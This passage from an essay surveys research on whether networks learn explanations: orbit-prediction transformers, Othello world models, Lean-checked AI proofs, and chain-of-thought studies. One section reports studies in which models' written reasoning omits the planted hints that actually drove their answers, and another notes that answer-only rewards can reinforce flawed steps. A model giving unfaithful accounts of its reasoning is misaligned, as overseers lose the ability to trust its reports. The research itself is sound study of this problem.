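In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions, as Kepler could, would also have learned Newton's explanation of their motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

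They then trained the network a little further, to output the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A network that already represented something like Newton's law should have needed little more, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

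In a larger test, they trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even contain the distance. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

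The search for a formula had to return something, so the five different strange formulas show only that the network's predictions followed no single law. The orbits barely reveal a planet's mass, because a light planet follows almost the same path as a heavier one. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied.

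They also gave a smaller test to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law, so a model can reproduce an explanation from text and still not recognize where it applies. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

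### Why the network missed Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The network had to learn that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu's team entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. The network's predictions improved, but it still did not represent the force precisely.

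The change that made the difference was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet moves approximately according to

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and if the sun's mass is fixed, the acceleration depends only on the current position. A network that receives just two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration. The researchers measured how well a simple weighted sum of its internal values matched the true force, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

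| Positions the network received | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network had learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. It also predicted more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour a network that represents the cause less well. Unlike the ambiguous survey about walking, these data contained enough information to work out the acceleration, but the network could predict well without doing so.

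Liu's result has an important limit, because all the planets in these simulations orbited a sun of the same mass. In Vafa's simulations the mass varied, and two positions aren't enough to determine it, so the same restriction would have made accurate prediction impossible there. Liu and colleagues also chose the restriction because they already knew Newton's answer. They suspect that a network with the right mechanism would do better in situations unlike its training data, but call this speculation.

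### A board inside the network

Work on the board game Othello seems at first to show the opposite. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a single move can alter many squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as D3 or C5, with no rules and no picture of the board. In new games, the network's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li's team retrained it without games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorized games.

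To check whether the network represents the board internally, the researchers trained a probe, a second small network that predicts the state of each square from the game network's internal values. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% when the game network had random weights. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes the board more simply, by recording whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent rather than whether it is black or white. With squares labelled this way, a weighted sum of the internal values predicted their state with over 99% accuracy.

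A probe can also find information that a network never uses. Li's team therefore altered the internal values until the probe showed one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. The moves did change, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding the board inside the network to finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of your game. In that comparison, Li's experiment is like swapping one of the seeds and hearing somebody call out different moves.

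*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models of different designs also learned the layout of the Othello board.

The network seems to rely on many local rules where a person would use a single general one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer fairly accurately with short rules about particular squares. For example, a unit might respond when a certain diagonal makes a certain move legal. Switching off the units for one such pattern harmed predictions along that pattern more than along others. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board, probably because shortcuts are enough once few squares are empty.

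### Why the two results are compatible

A network can hardly name legal moves in Othello without tracking most of the board, so training rewards it for keeping track. But a network can predict orbits very well without representing forces. The tests also differed, since Li's team looked for information that the network uses in the task it was trained for, while Vafa's team looked at what a network relies on when it has to learn a new task from a few examples.

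Vafa's team also ran their test on Othello networks, and the results were again poor. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it gave some discs the wrong colour, but the incorrect board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had learned as much of the board as its original task required.

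Learning Othello still helped with a new task. When trained to identify which player had more discs, a network that had already learned the game was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello as a case in which a network has learned a hidden internal model. That seems fair, as long as "model" doesn't imply that the network can use it to answer every question about the game.

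Partial models cause trouble when the world changes. Pearl contrasts a driver who has a map with one who has only a list of turns and is lost as soon as a road is blocked. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a nearly literal test of this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, training networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible, and they usually found the shortest route. Probes seemed to show that they kept track of the taxi's location. But the map implied by their directions contained impossible streets, and their performance broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

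The taxi paper also shows why a high rate of valid next steps proves so little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and room for 1,000 discs in each, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

These networks learned from records and could not try things out for themselves. Astra could act in the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, and after doing so it wrote down their mechanics as logical rules. That comes much closer to forming an explanatory model, although the designers built the games so that a newcomer could work out the rules.

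### Mathematics that a computer can check

If networks could only repeat familiar solutions, they should be bad at proving things that nobody has proved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to try their models on ten research-level questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

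By August, OpenAI could rely partly on a computer to check its model's proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from an early version of Astra, each of which solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. The fields range from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into the proof-checking language Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs contain no unproved steps. But Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

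Lean can accept a complete proof of the wrong theorem if the formal version is accidentally easier than the original, so a mathematician still has to compare the two statements.

The checked results are strong evidence that networks can do more than repeat solutions from their training data, but much weaker evidence that they can work out causes. Nobody can change a number's properties by intervening, so a mathematician never has to choose between two causal explanations, as someone interpreting the survey about walking must.

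### Whether a correct proof explains anything

A proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. Suppose somebody cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could prove that they can't by trying every arrangement. A shorter proof shows why they can't. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

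The colour proof explains why the dominoes can't fit, and it also answers "what if" questions. The task is still impossible with any other two squares of the same colour removed, or on a 10 by 10 board. The computer would have to search again for each of these cases.

Mathematicians raised a similar complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many readers felt they still didn't know why four colours are enough.

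Lean accepts both kinds of proof, so passing its check doesn't show that an AI-written proof explains anything. Mathematicians have to read the proof and see whether they can use its ideas elsewhere. OpenAI claims this has happened with an earlier result, its model's May 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. If the disproof has inspired other work, it probably contains an explanation that people can use. The network may still not have used it as an explanation, since readers sometimes supply the reason themselves, as doctors did with the asthma records. A better test would be to change one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model which steps of the proof still hold.

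## Whether explanations make networks perform better

If networks fall short because they lack explanations, giving them explanations should improve their results. Researchers have done this by adding explanations to the examples they show a language model and by having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Written reasoning has produced some of the largest gains of recent years, but it is much less clear that it helps because it explains the answer.

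### Explanations added to examples

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind gave language models a few solved examples of each of 40 difficult tasks, with or without a short explanation of each answer. Since any extra text might change the results, they also tried matched controls, such as the same explanation with its words scrambled or an explanation from a different example.

Real explanations helped the largest model more than the controls did, but the gain was modest, and smaller models did not benefit. Explanations the researchers had tuned on a few practice questions helped more.

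The explanations came after the answers in these examples, so the model didn't have to explain anything before answering a new question. Any benefit came from reading the explanations, perhaps because they made the task clearer.

### Steps before the answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. One of their problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt showed only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

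Adding eight worked examples to the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on a set of grade-school math problems, with no change to its weights. Larger models had done little better than smaller ones on such problems when they answered without writing out steps, so the apparent plateau depended partly on how people asked the questions. But the method lowered the scores of some small models. The smallest version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 2.6% to 0.4%, and small models generally wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

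Writing out steps also helped PaLM with inputs longer than any in its examples. The researchers showed it how to join the last letters of two-word names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn", and then tested it on names of three and four words. It failed when it answered directly and did much better with steps, though not as well as on two-word names. This is a small case of the extrapolation that Marcus had said networks couldn't do.

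As controls, Wei and colleagues also had the models write a row of dots instead of steps, or give the steps only after the answer. Neither worked noticeably better than answering at once. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with the harder set. They concluded that the steps did more than provide extra computation or remind the model of relevant knowledge. Experiments with later models have made that conclusion less certain.

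### Training that rewards only the answer

People had to write the steps in Wei's examples, whereas reasoning models find useful steps during training, when a program checks their answers. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A common version of this method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

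score of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 out of 16 attempts at the apple problem end in 9 and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, those 4 score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the 4 attempts and lowers it for the others. An attempt that reaches 9 through two mistakes that cancel out also scores +1.7. The procedure used for an early version of R1 did not check whether the steps were right.

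This kind of training therefore favours whatever text tends to come before correct answers. Sound reasoning is often the best way to reach a correct answer, but the reward doesn't require it.

### What dots can and can't do

There is a mathematical reason to expect written steps to help even if they explain nothing. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but some problems need a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the last. For example, a model might have to say where each of five cups ends up after a long series of swaps. If a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation is true, a standard language model that answers at once can't do this for series of every length, however it is trained. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap can, because everything it writes goes back through all the layers.

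Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that meaningless "filler" tokens don't remove this limit. A row of dots lets a model do many calculations in parallel, but the dots don't contain results that later calculations can use.

They therefore tested dots on a task that suits parallel calculation. A small network had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 numbers, which contain 220 sets of three, the network scored 66%, close to guessing, when it answered immediately, and 100% with dots before the answer.

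The network learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples showed the sums of pairs written out. Training on dots alone didn't work, and neither did training on written steps that depended on one another. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, performed no better with dots.

Some newer models do benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

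Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from the network's internal values at the dots in 82 to 94% of cases, with another language model choosing among the candidates. When they copied these values from one system of equations to another, the model changed its answer about 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it gave the answer to the other problem. The calculation therefore partly depended on the internal values at the dots.

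This hidden calculation still differed from written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in order from early layers to late ones, as they do when the model answers immediately, while with written steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Dots seem to spread one pass through the network over more positions, which fits the theory that they can't replace a chain of written results.

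### Wrong steps that still help

If the steps work as explanations, wrong ones should make models perform worse. Valmeekam's team tested this by training models from scratch to find paths through mazes. In the training data, each correct path came after a log of the squares that a standard search algorithm had considered. For some models, the researchers randomly swapped the logs so that each maze came with the log of a different maze.

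| Mazes used in training | Mazes used in testing | Correct paths, matching logs | Correct paths, swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on paths without logs solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes. The logs helped, but not by describing the maze the model had to solve.

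Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with rewards for correct paths. The share of mazes with random walls that the model with matching logs solved rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its logs that were valid fell from 81% to 43%.

Perhaps a model trained on matching logs learns to rely on them, so a mistake in its own log leads it to a wrong path, whereas a model trained on swapped logs learns to find the path without them. That would fit another of the team's results, in which swapping only a small share of the logs lowered accuracy. But a list of coordinates isn't much like an explanation in words, and these models were trained only on mazes.

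In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied models already trained on language. Developers often improve such a model by training it on another model's written reasoning, and they usually discard any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Yu's team trained some models only on reasoning that ended in correct answers and others only on reasoning that ended in wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the other group's accuracy and 94.7% of its improvement.

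This result is weaker evidence against the value of reasoning than it seems, because a solution with one arithmetic slip may otherwise be correct. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned ways of working, such as dividing a problem into parts and keeping up a long derivation. In support, they report that models also improved when trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

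Models can learn a great deal from a false explanation if it has the structure of a good one. The order of the steps appears to matter more than their accuracy. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that models learned well from solutions with wrong numbers or answers, but much less well when researchers shuffled, deleted or inserted steps.

Shuffling does less damage when a model only has to read a finished solution. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models still reached 83% accuracy after researchers removed all the prose from the steps and put the lines in arbitrary order. Accuracy depended most on the numbers and the stated answer. But finding an answer in a solution that already contains it is much easier than producing the solution.

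### Steps that leave out the reason

A chain of thought can improve a model's answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a particular option was correct. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

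Anyone who treats the model's chain of thought as an output explanation would be wrong about what caused these answers, even if every step were correct. Similarly, a student who has seen the answer key can write a plausible solution that never mentions it.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds similar problems without them. For example, a model may give the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but still weren't entirely reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another comparison in which reasoning models gave substantially more faithful accounts, but that comparison covered only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

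These studies don't show that written steps are useless. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it hardly needs the steps to reach its answer. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing something down, the steps are more likely to reflect the calculation. Brauer's team cites an argument by Emmons and colleagues that models then have difficulty hiding what they are doing from someone who reads the steps.

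### Explanation or computation

By 2026, researchers were testing two main accounts of why written steps help: the steps contain useful content, or they mainly give the network more computation before it has to answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, adds that the text serves as an external memory.

Even in the apple problem, these effects are hard to separate. Writing "23 − 20 = 3" shows a reader where the final 9 comes from, but it also sends more tokens through the network's layers and stores the 3 for the next step.

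Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, avoided part of this difficulty by asking simple factual questions, which need no calculation. They replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the extra length made a difference. On the first set, though, more repetition made the results worse beyond about 2,000 tokens.

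Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a related calculation in the same paper. If the figures are comparable, the empty phrase provided most of the gain on a single attempt. But when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question, the phrase did not match ordinary reasoning at any length.

The researchers then extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, and removed any that gave away the answer. Adding the remaining facts to the prompt helped more than adding meaningless text of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered correctly if the prompt included the first nine kings, and incorrectly if it included filler instead.

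Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many solutions from each of 25 models and compared longer and shorter solutions that followed the same plan. On a set of mathematics problems, the longer solutions were 1.9 percentage points more accurate for one family of models, but 0.5 points less accurate for 13 other reasoning models. Where longer solutions did better, they contained more checking, such as putting the answer back into the original equation. Restating a step at greater length didn't help.

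In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote solutions at greater length and hid the numbers. The longer versions usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points, but filler of the same length did not. They conclude that neither account is enough by itself. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) also argues that extra computation is too crude an account, because it doesn't explain why changing a few particular internal features can improve a model's reasoning.

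The content clearly matters, but much of the useful content isn't explanatory. A list of nine kings doesn't explain why Birendra was the tenth. Putting a solution back into an equation shows that it is correct without showing why. These steps supply information or catch mistakes, and either could improve a model's answers without any understanding of causes.

Nor do useful intermediate results have to be in words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes "latent reasoning" models, which feed their internal state back in as the next input:

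next input = g(current internal state)

where g either leaves the state unchanged or is a function that the model has learned. Unlike a row of dots, this lets each calculation start from the result of the last one. If such models came to match those that write in English, it would be strong evidence that reasoning needs stored intermediate results but not a readable explanation.

### Better results from better understanding

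Research into why written steps work has suggested ways to improve them. Gekhman's team had another model check every recalled fact with a web search. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions partly explain this gap, since they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained among attempts at the same question.

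Gekhman and colleagues then estimated that keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set of questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. The facts were checked using web searches, so the model wouldn't have achieved this gain alone.

Researchers less often look inside a network and come away with a more capable design. In one example from 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large image networks were using patches of plain background for internal calculations, which spoiled the information about those parts of the picture. They added a few blank inputs, called registers, for the networks to use instead. The problem disappeared, and the networks improved somewhat at tasks such as outlining objects. Like filler dots, registers provide room for calculation without adding any content.

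In this case, people needed an explanation of the network, but giving the network one would not have improved its performance, which depended on having more room for computation.

### Explicit steps that nobody programmed

Critics can fairly claim part of the credit for written reasoning, because they had said that larger networks would not be enough and that AI needed explicit reasoning. PaLM's score on grade-school mathematics more than tripled when it wrote down its steps, whereas making models larger had done little for direct answers. Tracking the shuffled cups also comes close to being a wall in the strict sense for models that answer at once. The argument for this limit resembles the proof about the perceptron, except that it depends on an unproven conjecture and no longer applies once the model can write down its steps.

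Browning and LeCun, who defended deep learning, were right that networks would learn symbolic reasoning steps from examples. PaLM needed only eight examples to start using such steps on these problems. Later models improved through rewards for correct answers, without built-in rules for arithmetic or search.

However, learned steps lack the exactness that Marcus wanted from symbols. A conventional search program always produces a valid log of its search. The maze model often didn't, and training it to give better answers made its logs worse. Marcus could reasonably say that such a model imitates an algorithm without following it, though a defender could answer that it found many more correct paths.

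PaLM provides mixed evidence for the claim that missing explanations hold networks back. It could already explain the apple problem in 2022, but it needed to write the explanation before the answer so that it could use the intermediate results.
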